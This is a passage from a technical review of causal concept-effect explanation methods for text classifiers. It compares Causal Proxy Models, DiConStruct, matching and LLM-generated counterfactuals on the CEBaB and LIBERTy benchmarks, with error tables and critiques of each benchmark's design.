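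Both versions need many training pairs. The researchers used 19,684 pairs based on human edits or, as a cheaper alternative, 74,574 pairs of different reviews whose labels differ in one concept. Using the second kind amounts to matching, but the copies were more accurate than Approx, probably partly because training averages over the matches. If a review has two matches with five-star probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the output that minimises the cross-entropy is about 0.6.

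Human edits gave much better results. For most of the explained models, copies trained on these edits were a little more accurate than GPT-3 given examples of them.

A Causal Proxy Model never runs the explained model on a new text, which is its main weakness as an explanation. If the explained model gives odd predictions for reviews that praise a waiter by name, and the training pairs contain no such reviews, the proxy cannot learn this behavior. Running the explained model on a generated review might reveal it.

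Wu and colleagues suggest replacing the model being explained with its copy. The copies predicted star ratings about as well as the originals, and they explained their own outputs more accurately than the originals' outputs. This helps a developer who can choose which model to deploy, but not an auditor who has to explain the model already in use.

### Building the causal graph into the explanation

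The methods described so far use a causal graph only to decide what to hold fixed. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) makes a structural causal model part of the explanation. It uses a second model to copy a binary classifier's score in two steps. First, a neural network computes a noise term for each concept from the input. The model then computes each concept's value from its noise term and the concepts that cause it, and the score depends on the concepts that point to it in the graph.

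Training rewards the model for predicting the concept labels, reproducing the classifier's score, and keeping the noise terms independent. To find a concept's effect, the researchers follow Pearl's three steps. They take the noise terms from the network, set the concept to present or absent, and recalculate the score. They call the result a total effect, but they also describe holding the other concepts' predictions fixed, which would give the direct effect.

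Moreira and colleagues tested the method on bird photos and online payments, some of them fraudulent, with concepts such as "suspicious device" for the payments. The most flexible version reproduced the classifiers' scores with an average error of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. That version receives the classifier's score as an input, which makes a low error easier to achieve. The version without that input had errors of 0.06 and 0.03, about the same as a concept bottleneck model trained to copy the same scores.

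Even a model that reproduces the original's scores perfectly could respond differently when a concept changes, as in Gat and colleagues' proof about non-causal methods. The effects from *DiConStruct* depend on a causal graph that the user must supply and on the list of concepts being complete, which the paper acknowledges is a strong assumption.

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, use a graph in a different way. In the graphs discussed so far, concepts in the world cause the text, and the text causes the prediction. Theirs runs from the text to the concepts that a language model perceives in it, and from those to its prediction. The method has to discover both the concepts and the arrows:

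1. The language model classifies each text.
2. It proposes concepts that distinguish the predicted classes, and records for each text which classes each concept supports.
3. It rewrites the texts to create combinations of concepts that are missing from the data.
4. A causal discovery algorithm, which infers arrows from patterns of statistical dependence, draws the graph.

The third step produces the counterfactual chains. Suppose a patient reports a strong headache that gets worse in the light, and the model counts the sensitivity to light as evidence for migraine. The model rewrites the message so that this concept no longer supports migraine, for instance by leaving out the mention of light. If the rewrite changes the intended concept and at most one or two others, it joins the dataset and becomes the starting point for the next change. Otherwise the model gets feedback and tries again,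 up to five times. Each original text starts a chain of 11 rounds, with one attempted change per concept in each round.

If two concepts nearly always occur together, no regression can tell their effects apart, a problem S-Learner shares. Rewriting addresses this by creating the missing cases, where one concept occurs without the other. But the rule for accepting rewrites may distort the data. If changing one concept naturally affects three others, the method rejects the realistic rewrite and keeps an unusual one.

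Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues applied the method to Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b on medical diagnosis, film reviews and choosing the better of two answers. On the synthetic medical data, all three models proposed concepts that matched the symptoms used to create the texts. On the film reviews, the proposed concepts differed between models.

The researchers had no correct graph to compare with, so they tested whether the concepts with arrows to the prediction are good predictors of it. For every model and task, these concepts predicted the output with higher accuracy than the average for sets that lacked at least one of them. For Gemini's diagnoses, the accuracy was 67%, compared with an average of 61% for the other sets. Adding the rewritten texts to the data also improved the predictions.

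The average is easy to beat, since it includes sets with only one concept. The ranking is stronger evidence: in every setting, the graph's concepts were among the three most predictive of dozens of sets at least half of the time. But this is still a test of correlation. It doesn't compare the graph's arrows with how the model's output changes when a rewrite alters a concept.

The same language model also proposes the concepts, labels the texts, writes the changes and judges them. The researchers warn that errors in these steps may carry over to the graph. An arrow could also reflect how the model answers questions about concepts, which may differ from how it classifies a text.

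### What each method needs

The table leaves out counterfactual chains, which produce a graph rather than an estimate for one text. They need no human labels but thousands of calls to the language model.

| Method | Concept labels | Counterfactual pairs | Pool of texts | Access to the explained model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Learner | For training | None | None | Outputs | A regression for each explained model |
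| Approx | For the pool | None | Yes | Outputs | One classifier per concept |
| Learned matching | For training and the pool; a language model can supply them | Generated for training | Yes | Outputs | One encoder per concept |
| Generation | None | None, or a dozen as examples | None | Outputs | A language-model call for each edit |
| Causal Proxy Model | To form pairs and choose source reviews | Tens of thousands | Hidden-state version only | Weights | Retraining for each explained model |
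| *DiConStruct* | For training | None | None | Outputs | Training for each explained model |

Only *DiConStruct* takes a causal graph as a formal input, but users of all these methods have to decide which concepts to hold fixed. That decision is easiest to change with generation, where it is a sentence in the prompt. Generation can also handle a new concept immediately, while a Causal Proxy Model would need new training pairs.

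Matches and edits don't depend on the explained model. A firm choosing between five hiring models can edit each CV once and run all five on the edited CVs. With S-Learner, *DiConStruct* or a Causal Proxy Model, it would have to train a separate explainer for each model.

Generating an edited CV takes 2.45 seconds, so 500 take about 20 minutes. That hardly matters for an occasional audit, but the delay matters more for a service that explains every decision as it makes it. Privacy can matter too, because a hospital may not be allowed to send patients' messages to an outside company. It could instead run a smaller language model on its own computers, or use matching, which would require keeping a pool of other patients' messages.

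## Human-written counterfactuals as the reference

All the methods in the last section try to make up for the lack of a counterfactual text. For CEBaB (Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark), Abraham and colleagues paid people to write these texts, so that they could compare each method's estimate with a measured effect. Earlier comparisons had used synthetic data or simple rules, such as swapping the names and pronouns in a sentence. CEBaB was the first large dataset of its kind for natural text, and a year later Gat and colleagues still called it the only established benchmark for causal explanation methods.

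### Making the pairs

The starting point was 2,299 reviews of 1,084 American restaurants from the booking site OpenTable, all written in 2010. In early 2022, 254 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk did three jobs:

1. **Editing.** A worker received a review and a goal, such as making the food negative or hiding the reviewer's opinion of the service, and had to leave everything else as it was. The pay was $0.25 per edit.
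2. **Validation.** Five workers labelled each concept in a text as positive, negative or "can't tell", which became the value "unknown".
3. **Rating.** Five workers gave the whole text between one and five stars.

The edits brought the total to 15,089 texts, and the pay for the editing works out at about $3,200. One original text read "The food was average, but the service was terrible." and had two stars. The worker who had to make it positive about the food changed "average" to "above average", and the new version got three stars.

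A label counts if at least three of the five workers chose it. By this rule, 99% of the edits achieved their goal, and 88% of the texts have an agreed star rating. Workers sometimes labelled texts they had edited themselves, but removing those labels would have changed the majority in only 24 cases.

Two texts form an edit pair if they come from the same original and their labels differ in only one concept. A pair can include the original or consist of two edits. For example, "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter" and "Excellent decor, but rude waiter" are two edits that form a pair for food. There are 9,768 edit pairs.

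A classifier or explanation method that saw several versions of the same review during training, along with their ratings, could learn the effect of food just by comparing them. Abraham and colleagues therefore keep all versions of a review in the same part of the data (training, development or test). They also provide a restricted training set with one text from each family of versions, which has 1,755 texts instead of 11,728. They used this set for all their experiments, because in practice nobody has edited copies of the training data. They put families with a disputed rating in the training data, so every test text has an agreed number of stars.

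### Three distances

The reference effect for a pair is the explained model's output for one text minus its output for the other. An explanation method sees only the first text, and has to estimate this difference. Its score is the ICaCE-Error, the average distance between the reference effect r and the estimate e over all pairs in the test set D:

ICaCE-Error = (1/|D|) Σ Dist(r, e).

Both r and e are vectors with one entry per star rating. Abraham and colleagues use three distances, where ‖r‖ is the length of r, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

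- **L2** = ‖r − e‖. This depends on both the direction and the size of the estimate.
- **Cosine distance** = 1 − (r · e) / (‖r‖ ‖e‖). This depends only on direction. It is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite.
- **Norm difference** = | ‖r‖ − ‖e‖ |. This depends only on size.

The effect of a friendlier waiter in the lobster example was (−0.01, −0.04, −0.09, −0.31, +0.45), which has a length of 0.56. Here are three invented estimates of it:

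| Estimate | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the true effect: (−0.002, −0.008, −0.018, −0.062, +0.09) | 0.44 | **0** | 0.44 |
| Roughly right: (−0.10, −0.05, −0.05, −0.15, +0.35) | **0.21** | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Every sign reversed: (+0.01, +0.04, +0.09, +0.31, −0.45) | 1.11 | 2 | **0** |

Each estimate scores best on one distance. The last estimate has a perfect norm difference even though it implies that a friendlier waiter would lower the restaurant's star rating, so the norm difference is not very informative on its own.

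None of the three distances accounts for the order of the star ratings. Suppose the true effect moves a probability of 0.4 from four stars to five. An estimate that moves it from one star to five is much further from the truth than one that moves it from three stars to five, but both have the same error on all three distances.

### Raters and BERT

We can also use the pairs to compare a concept's effect on human ratings with its effect on a classifier. Abraham and colleagues did this for a BERT model trained to predict the number of stars. They measured the effect on BERT for each pair as the change in its most probable rating. The table gives the average changes in stars.

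| Concept | Negative to positive: raters | BERT | Negative to unknown: raters | BERT | Unknown to positive: raters | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | 1.37 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

For changes from negative to positive, the concepts have the same order of effect on BERT's predictions as on the human ratings. The effects are close in size for food and noise, but changing the service moves BERT's prediction by 1.42 stars and the human rating by only 0.98. Service seems to have about 45% more weight in BERT's predictions than it should, judging by the raters. BERT's figure varied by only about 0.04 between five training runs, so the difference isn't an accident of one run. An explanation of BERT that put the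 effect of service at 0.98 would be wrong, even though it would match the raters.

If a review exists in all three versions, its steps from negative to unknown and from unknown to positive must add up to its step from negative to positive. But the raters' average steps for food add up to 1.37 + 1.02 = 2.39, while their average step from negative to positive is 1.84. This can happen because each average covers a different set of pairs. Food has 898 pairs from negative to positive, 1,316 from negative to unknown and 1,291 from unknown to positive. The counts for noise are even more uneven, at 1,145, 208 and 260 in the same order.

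BERT's averages, by contrast, nearly add up, with 1.82 against 1.90 for food and 1.34 against 1.42 for service. This suggests they cover a different and more balanced selection of pairs. The raters' averages cover the whole dataset, including the families excluded from the test set because of a disputed rating.

This weakens the comparison between the raters and BERT. If we add the two smaller steps for service, the effect on human ratings is 1.44, practically the same as BERT's 1.42. These numbers aren't firm evidence that this BERT overweights a concept, though the method of comparison is sound and a model can do so. Settling the question would require measuring both effects on the same pairs. Tests of explanation methods don't have this problem, since every method explains the same pairs.

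### The baseline that was hard to beat

Abraham and colleagues tested six established methods and a simple baseline, Approx, which runs the model on a random review with the right concept labels. The table gives the errors for BERT. The last row is for a random baseline that returns the difference between two random sets of probabilities.

| Method | Knows the new value | Uses the other concepts' labels | Subtracts the model's output for the review | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
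|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.81 | 0.61 | **0.44** |
| S-Learner | Yes | Yes | No | **0.74** | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| ConExp | Yes | No | No | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | No | No | Yes | 0.80 | **0.59** | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | No | No | Yes | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | No | No | No | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | No | No | No | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random | No | No | No | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

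The main result was that most methods did not beat Approx. Approx had the best norm difference by a wide margin, and on cosine distance it was level with INLP, whose score varied by 0.03 between runs. On L2, only S-Learner was clearly better than Approx.

Which explanation method performs best depends more on the distance measure than on the model being explained. Abraham and colleagues' leaderboard compares Approx, S-Learner and INLP on four explained models. S-Learner has the lowest L2 error for every model. Approx has the lowest norm difference for three of them and is 0.01 behind on the fourth, GPT-2. INLP has the best cosine distance for BERT and RoBERTa, but scores 1.00 for GPT-2, no better than random.

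These scores are easier to judge against another baseline that always reports no effect. Its estimate has zero length, so its L2 error and norm difference would both equal the length of the reference effect. We can estimate that length from TCAV's row, where the L2 error is 0.82, the norm difference is 0.78 and the cosine distance is 1.00. A method would get these scores if its estimates were tiny and pointed in no particular direction, so the reference effects for BERT must have an average length of about 0.8.

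So a method that always reported no effect would have an L2 error of about 0.8 for BERT, the same as Approx and INLP. For the LSTM, an older type of network, CausaLM apparently reported almost no effect. Its L2 error and norm difference were both 0.76, and its cosine distance was 1.00. Approx had an L2 error of 0.86 for the LSTM, so on this measure it was worse than a method that always reported no effect.

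The way Approx works explains this pattern. Its estimate is the difference between two real model outputs, so it tends to have a realistic size, which is all the norm difference measures. But the matched review differs from the original in many ways besides the concept, and those differences add noise that L2 includes. When Gat and colleagues later averaged over ten matches instead of using one, Approx's L2 error for BERT fell from 0.81 to 0.68, while its norm difference hardly changed (0.45 to 0.43).

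The baseline's advantage is more convincing on a simpler task. Abraham and colleagues also trained classifiers to label reviews as only positive or negative, leaving out three-star reviews. For BERT, Approx then had an L2 error of 0.19, compared with 0.31 for S-Learner and TCAV and 0.51 for INLP. By the same reasoning as before, always reporting no effect would score about 0.3, and only Approx did clearly better.

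### How much the methods were told

As the table shows, the methods didn't all have the same information. Approx and S-Learner had the most, and TCAV and ConceptSHAP the least, so the comparison may not be fair.

Suppose a method gives the same estimate e whether a review's opinion of the food changes from negative to positive or from positive to negative. The true effects are r and −r, so if the angle between r and e is θ, the two cosine distances are 1 − cos θ and 1 + cos θ, which average 1 whatever e is. This is roughly the case for TCAV, because its separator in this experiment learns to distinguish reviews that mention the concept from reviews that don't, and puts praise and complaints in the same group. TCAV scored between 1.00 and 1.02 for all four models. These scores don't show whether it can tell an important concept from an unimportant one.

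The other distances disadvantage TCAV and ConceptSHAP for a different reason. Neither method normally reports a change in probability, so Abraham and colleagues had to adapt both. For TCAV, they squeezed the raw derivative into the range from −1 to 1. Such an estimate can have the right size only by chance, so the L2 error and the norm difference partly measure the adaptation.

INLP doesn't use the new value either, but it does well on cosine distance, probably because the starting value often indicates the direction of the effect. Removing a complaint about the food usually raises the predicted rating, as does turning the complaint into praise, while removing praise or turning it into a complaint usually lowers the rating. So removal gives the right direction for every change that starts from "positive" or "negative". It doesn't help with changes that start from "unknown", because there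 is nothing to remove.

INLP's norm difference of 0.73 is close to what a method that estimated every effect as zero would get, so its estimates must have been far too small. In Feder and colleagues' experiments on gender and race, however, INLP overestimated every effect.

The model's output for the original review is informative by itself. Gat and colleagues tested a method that runs the model on a random review with the new concept value, without matching anything else. For BERT, its cosine distance was 0.62, about as good as S-Learner's 0.63. The estimate and the reference effect both subtract the model's output for the original review, so they tend to point the same way even if the random review has little to do with the original. For example, if BERT gives the original one star, almost any other review will get more stars, and the counterfactual can't get fewer. ConExp also uses the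 new value but ignores the output for the particular review, and its cosine distance was 0.72. A good cosine distance is therefore weak evidence that a method has measured the effect of the concept.

Unequal information explains much but not all of the ranking. INLP was more accurate than CausaLM on L2 and cosine distance, though both had the same information about the change. Abraham and colleagues suggest that staying close to the explained model helps, as INLP and Approx do, whereas CausaLM trains a new one. Having less information about the change is also a real limitation for a user who wants to know about a particular new value.

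### Scores since 2022

The first large improvement came from Causal Proxy Models, which are copies of the explained model retrained to imitate its response to a change. For BERT, Wu and colleagues reported an L2 error of 0.45 for both versions, against a previous best of 0.74. The input version also reduced the cosine distance from 0.59 to 0.35 and the norm difference from 0.44 to 0.24. The previous best scores on these three metrics came from three different methods (S-Learner, INLP and Approx), and the input version improved on all of them.

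However, these copies trained on human edits, which the restricted training set leaves out. When Wu and colleagues replaced the edits with pairs of different reviews, the L2 error of the input version was 0.63, an improvement of only 0.11, compared with 0.29 with the edits.

Gat and colleagues compared ways of writing or finding a substitute text. They explained five models: DistilBERT (a smaller BERT), BERT, RoBERTa and two versions of the language model Llama 2, which they simply asked for a star rating. The scores below are averages over all five models and three distances.

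| Method | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Generation by T5, fine-tuned on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Generation by ChatGPT, three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Generation by ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the learned encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching with ordinary encoders | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Random review with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |
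| Propensity matching | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The L2 errors for BERT are easier to interpret than an average over three distances. With one text, they were 0.42 for T5, 0.45 for ChatGPT with three examples, 0.70 for the learned encoder, 0.81 for Approx and 0.96 for a random review. Approx also scored 0.81 in Abraham and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that the papers' results are at least roughly comparable. If so, ChatGPT was as accurate as a Causal Proxy Model trained on thousands of human edits. The learned encoder was somewhat better than S-Learner (0.74), and a random review was worse than reporting no effect.

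The gap between generation and matching is large, but the benchmark's design favours generation. The reference is a single edit of the original review and keeps much of its wording. A language model's edit also keeps much of that wording, so it resembles the reference in ways unrelated to the concept. A matched review by another diner lacks this resemblance, even if it would be a fair sample under Abraham and colleagues' definition, which averages over ways of writing. This might partly explain why matching did better on Toker and colleagues' later benchmark.

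The errors in Gao and Chen's experiment with hidden concepts are on a different scale (Approx has an L2 error of 1.52 for BERT), so we can compare them only with each other. When they hid two concepts instead of one, S-Learner's error rose from 1.10 to 1.29, while a Causal Proxy Model's rose only from 0.98 to 1.01. This makes sense, since the proxy reads the whole text and not just the labels. Approx's error did not change.

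### Limits of the reviews

Toker and colleagues criticise the benchmark for covering a single task, with short, simple texts and only four concepts. For testing causal methods, the most important limitation is that the benchmark's causal graph has no arrows between concepts, so a method that wrongly held mediators fixed would score no worse.

The reviews are also a narrow sample. In the documentation, Abraham and colleagues call the dataset "highly limited" for real-world tasks and say they made no effort to cover different cuisines or regions. A method's error on these reviews is therefore some evidence of how well it would work on other reviews, but much weaker evidence of how well it would work on medical notes.

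### Limits of the edits

An edit is also only a guess at the true counterfactual, because the worker who wrote it wasn't at the restaurant. Many edits were large, too. Abraham and colleagues measured how many characters each edit changed, relative to the length of the longer text. The results cluster around 0.28 and 0.77, so many workers replaced or deleted most of the review.

The five validators check that an edit changed the right concept, and the labels show whether it changed any of the other three. Nobody checks for changes to anything else. Abraham and colleagues print a random sample of pairs, and some of them have this problem:

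- "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" counts as negative about ambiance. In the version that was supposed to hide the ambiance, "hated" has become "loved". Most validators agreed that this text gives no opinion on ambiance, so the edit succeeded. But the rating went from one star to five, and the benchmark treats all four stars as the effect of no longer mentioning the ambiance.
- "At the heart of it, this is a HOTEL restaurant." had three stars. To make the noise negative, a worker changed "a HOTEL restaurant" to "an extremely loud restaurant", which got one star. The remark about the hotel disappeared along the way.

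A method that correctly predicted the effect of ambiance alone would have a large error on the first pair, while a generator that had learned the workers' habit of changing the general mood would have a smaller one.

Workers may also choose stronger words than diners do, because strangers have to recognise the new value. In the printed sample, they wrote "horrid", "foul", "amazing" and "extremely loud". If this is common, the reference effects are larger than those of ordinary praise and complaints. Methods that train on human edits would learn these larger effects, while methods that match real reviews would appear to underestimate them.

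Abraham and colleagues tested whether individual workers have a recognisable style by training RoBERTa to identify which of the ten most prolific workers had written a text. The model was right 14% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, so individual style is probably a minor problem. But the test can't detect habits that all the workers share, such as strong wording.

Finally, two careful workers can make different edits. For 176 combinations of review and goal, the dataset contains two edits that reach the same value by different routes. Most of these pairs differ by no more than one star in their agreed rating, which Abraham and colleagues consider a minor effect. That is minor for an average over hundreds of reviews, but the main score uses individual effects, and changing the service from negative to positive moves the average rating by only 0.98 stars. If two valid edits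 of a review lead to different outputs, no estimate can match both, so even a perfect method would have an error above zero. Running BERT on both edits in each of the 176 pairs would give a rough estimate of this minimum error, and so of how far below 0.42 a method could get.

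## Counterfactuals generated from a known causal model

Toker and colleagues avoid the guesswork of human editing by generating text through a process they define. For their benchmark, LIBERTy, they write the structural equations and have a language model turn the results into text, so they can change one concept and run everything again. They released it in January 2026 and published it that July in the Findings of ACL, a series of papers from a computational linguistics conference.

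### One applicant, written twice

In the CV dataset, every concept is a number. Gender is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, race runs from 0 to 3 (Black, Hispanic, White, Asian), age from 0 to 2, and education from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). Four of the equations are:

- education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise
- experience = 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise
- certificates = 0.15 × (education + experience) + noise
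- quality = 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + noise

The program rounds each result and keeps it within the concept's range. "Quality" is the label that the explained models have to predict. To make a pair of texts, Toker and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Draw the noise terms and calculate the concepts in order, causes before effects.
2. Draw a persona (some facts about the applicant's motivation, skills and family) and a template (the outline of a real personal statement).
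3. Have GPT-4o write the statement from the concept values, persona and template. GPT-4o doesn't see the equations or the graph.
4. Set one concept to a new value and recalculate everything that depends on it, with the old noise.
5. Have GPT-4o write the statement again, with the same persona and template.

Here is an example with invented noise for a White applicant in the middle age group who doesn't volunteer.

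| | Noise | As a woman | As a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.1 | 1.3: bachelor's | 1.7: master's |
| Experience | 0.6 | 1.4: 6–10 years | 1.7: 11–25 years |
| Certificates | 0.1 | 0.4: no | 0.7: yes |
| Quality | 0.1 | 0.7: potential hire | 1.6: recommended |

These are Pearl's three steps, except that the program has stored the noise and doesn't need to infer it by abduction. The reference effect is the explained model's output for the second text minus its output for the first. It is a total effect, so it includes any response by the model to the counterfactual man's better degree and longer career.

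### Why the writing can't be random

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible token and normally draws one at random. If GPT-4o did this, the two statements would differ because of the draws as well as the concept. Nobody could hold the draws fixed, because the recorded noise doesn't include them. Toker and colleagues report that random drawing often produces an entirely new story. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero so that GPT-4o always picks the most probable token.

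As a result, each set of concept values yields only one text, and the texts become generic and repetitive. The personas and templates restore variety as noise that the program can store.

Temperature zero makes the rewriting repeatable, but it doesn't keep the rest of the text the same. In one printed pair, the only intended change is to the applicant's socioeconomic background, from low to medium. The original describes testing strategies that improved her campaigns. The counterfactual cuts most of this and adds that she has "embraced opportunities to lead teams". Changing one word in the prompt can alter a token in the output, and every later token depends on the ones before it.

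The benchmark counts the new leadership experience as part of the effect of socioeconomic status, because the process produced it. An auditor who asked about social background would probably disagree. Such changes also set a minimum error for all explanation methods, since none can predict that GPT-4o will mention leadership.

### Reusing the dice

An alternative is to let the model draw at random and then reuse the same random numbers for the counterfactual. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, do this with a standard trick. Let ℓ(w) be the model's score for token w before it converts the scores to probabilities. The model writes

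token = argmax over w of [ℓ(w) + u(w)],

where each u(w) is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution. This selects every token with exactly the probability the model gives it, but all the randomness is now in u, which we can keep.

Suppose the choice is between "driven" with a probability of 0.6 and "eager" with 0.4. The logarithms of these probabilities, −0.51 and −0.92, can serve as scores. If the noise is 0.3 for "driven" and 0.5 for "eager", the totals are −0.21 and −0.42, and the model writes "driven". If the changed prompt shifts the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the same noise gives −0.06 and −0.70, so the word stays. If it shifts them to 0.3 and 0.7, the totals are −0.90 and +0.14, and the word becomes "eager". A token can be replaced only by one that has become more likely relative to it. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a similar two-token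 example to explain this property, which is called counterfactual stability.

The method also works for a text whose noise nobody recorded. Ravfogel and colleagues sample noise values that would have led the model to produce exactly that text, then run the altered model with them.

Their experiments show that sharing the noise limits drift but doesn't eliminate it. They edited a language model, GPT2-XL, to place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated 500 continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences. The texts still changed by 10% to 15%. Among 75 sentences that had placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the counterfactuals moved it to Rome, often changing other details too. In one, the museum's founder changed from a Frenchman to a pope.

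The choice of Gumbel noise is also partly a convention. We could instead draw a token by laying the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and taking the token on which a random number falls. This method gives the same probabilities as Gumbel noise before and after any intervention, but it can give different counterfactuals, which depend on the arbitrary order of the tokens. Counterfactual stability rules out this method but not every other alternative to Gumbel noise. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that Gumbel noise is the only choice if the model adds independent noise from one distribution to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. That assumption comes from a classic theory of human choice, and a language model's outputs cannot confirm it.

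Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that the Gumbel method preserves tokens when it should preserve meaning. In their example, a language model playing a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. We want to know what it would have done if it had met a lion. Reusing the noise makes option 2 more likely, but in the lion scene option 2 is to face the animal. Pona and colleagues instead carry over an abstract property of the choice, here caution, and select an action that fits it. Someone has to choose the property, but their method needs only samples from the model, while the Gumbel method needs the model's score for every token.

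Using Gumbel noise in LIBERTy would allow more natural texts and might reduce accidental changes like the leadership experience. But it would require access to all of the model's token scores, and the references would then depend on the convention about noise.

### Nurses, patients and applicants

LIBERTy has three datasets. Each provides 1,500 texts for the explained models and 500 for the explanation methods, without counterfactuals. The test pairs are separate, and each original text has counterfactuals for three randomly chosen changes.

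| Dataset | Text | Label | Concepts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview between a nurse and a personnel officer | None, verbal or physical violence | Gender, age, race, years as a nurse, licence, department, seniority | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Seven symptoms, each absent, mild or strong | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Not recommended, potential hire or recommended | Gender, race, age, education, socioeconomic status, experience, volunteering, certificates | 998 |

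Toker and colleagues adapted the violence graph from a study of nurses in Minnesota and based the other graphs on medical sources and US labour statistics. In the disease data, the label is the illness, which causes the symptoms, and the symptoms shape the post. Intervening on a symptom therefore leaves the patient's true disease unchanged, although it may change a classifier's diagnosis. In the other two datasets, the concepts cause the label.

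Thirteen graduates checked a sample of 349 texts and 312 pairs. They rated fluency at 4.85 out of 5 and coherence at 4.79. For the pairs, they rated how likely it was that the same person had written the second text in a parallel world where the concept was different, with an average of 4.44.

The CVs scored lowest, with 4.07 for the pairs. Only 84.7% of the intended concept values were stated in the CVs or could be inferred from them, compared with 97.9% for the interviews and 100% for the medical posts. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters out socially sensitive information. If a CV and its counterfactual both leave out the applicant's race, the measured effect of race can be close to zero even for a classifier that would respond strongly if race were included.

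### The scores

The first of the two measures is the average error, the mean of the three distances from CEBaB (L2, cosine and norm difference). The other is order-faithfulness, which Toker and colleagues apply to individual texts, whereas Gat and colleagues' theorem was about averages. Take two changes to the same CV, and suppose their effects on the three class probabilities are:

| | Reference | Estimate |
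|---|---|---|
| Doctorate instead of bachelor's | (−0.30, −0.10, +0.40) | (−0.10, +0.05, +0.05) |
| Man instead of woman | (−0.10, −0.05, +0.15) | (−0.05, −0.05, +0.10) |
| Difference | (−0.20, −0.05, +0.25) | (−0.05, +0.10, −0.05) |

The signs in the bottom row agree only for the first class, so the score is 1/3. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5 on LIBERTy's texts, and only prompted Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o. The last two columns of the table show the average published error for each group.

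| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness | Error, fine-tuned models | Error, prompted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, DeBERTa fine-tuned on the label | **0.34** | **0.74** | **0.27** | **0.44** |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Matching, DeBERTa without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
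| Generation by Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.65 | – |
| Always reporting no effect (estimated) | 0.56 | – | 0.58 | 0.52 |

On CEBaB, generation by a language model performed better than every matching method that used an ordinary pool of reviews, but here it performs worse than all of them, and its order-faithfulness is no better than chance.

The bottom row is a rough calculation, like the one for CEBaB. The published effect sizes imply that the reference effects have an average length of about 0.33. If we count the cosine distance as 1, the mean of the three distances is about 0.56. So generation is about as accurate as predicting no effect. For the prompted models, only matching with the fine-tuned encoder clearly improves on that.

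LEACE's scores aren't directly comparable with those of the other methods, because Toker and colleagues used it only on the disease data, where erasing a symptom has a natural meaning, and only on the fine-tuned models. For the same dataset and models, generation had an error of 0.59 and the best matcher 0.29, so LEACE still comes last. We would expect low order-faithfulness from a method that ignores the concept's new value.

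Rankings of concepts for a whole dataset were more accurate. On average, matching with the fine-tuned encoder ordered 84% of concept pairs correctly, compared with 82% for matching on concept probabilities and 62% for generation. ConceptSHAP, which Toker and colleagues tested only on this task and only on the fine-tuned models, ordered 41% correctly. Even good rankings had errors that would matter to an auditor. Race had the third-largest effect on GPT-4o's assessment of CVs, but neither the best matcher nor generation placed it in the top three.

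### Why the ranking reversed

Toker and colleagues argue that the older benchmark, CEBaB, favors language models because it tests how well a method imitates human editing, which they do well. On LIBERTy, a language model's edits fail because they follow the model's own assumptions rather than the process that produced the text.

An editor can't know this process. Given the statement of a woman with a bachelor's degree, Gemini can't infer that the same applicant would have had a master's if she were a man. Some of the equations also contradict common sense. In LIBERTy, more education gives applicants more work experience at the same age, while a sensible editor who adds a doctorate would probably remove a few years of work.

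But this doesn't seem to be the main problem, because generation had its largest error on the disease data, where a change has few consequences. The error there was 0.67, compared with 0.47 for workplace violence and 0.52 for CVs. Only two of the seven symptoms in the disease data (sensitivity to light and nasal congestion) affect another symptom, so for the other five it is correct to change the symptom and leave everything else alone. When the explained model was Llama, generation's order-faithfulness was 0.10, far below what guessing would give, so something more systematic than noise must have gone wrong.

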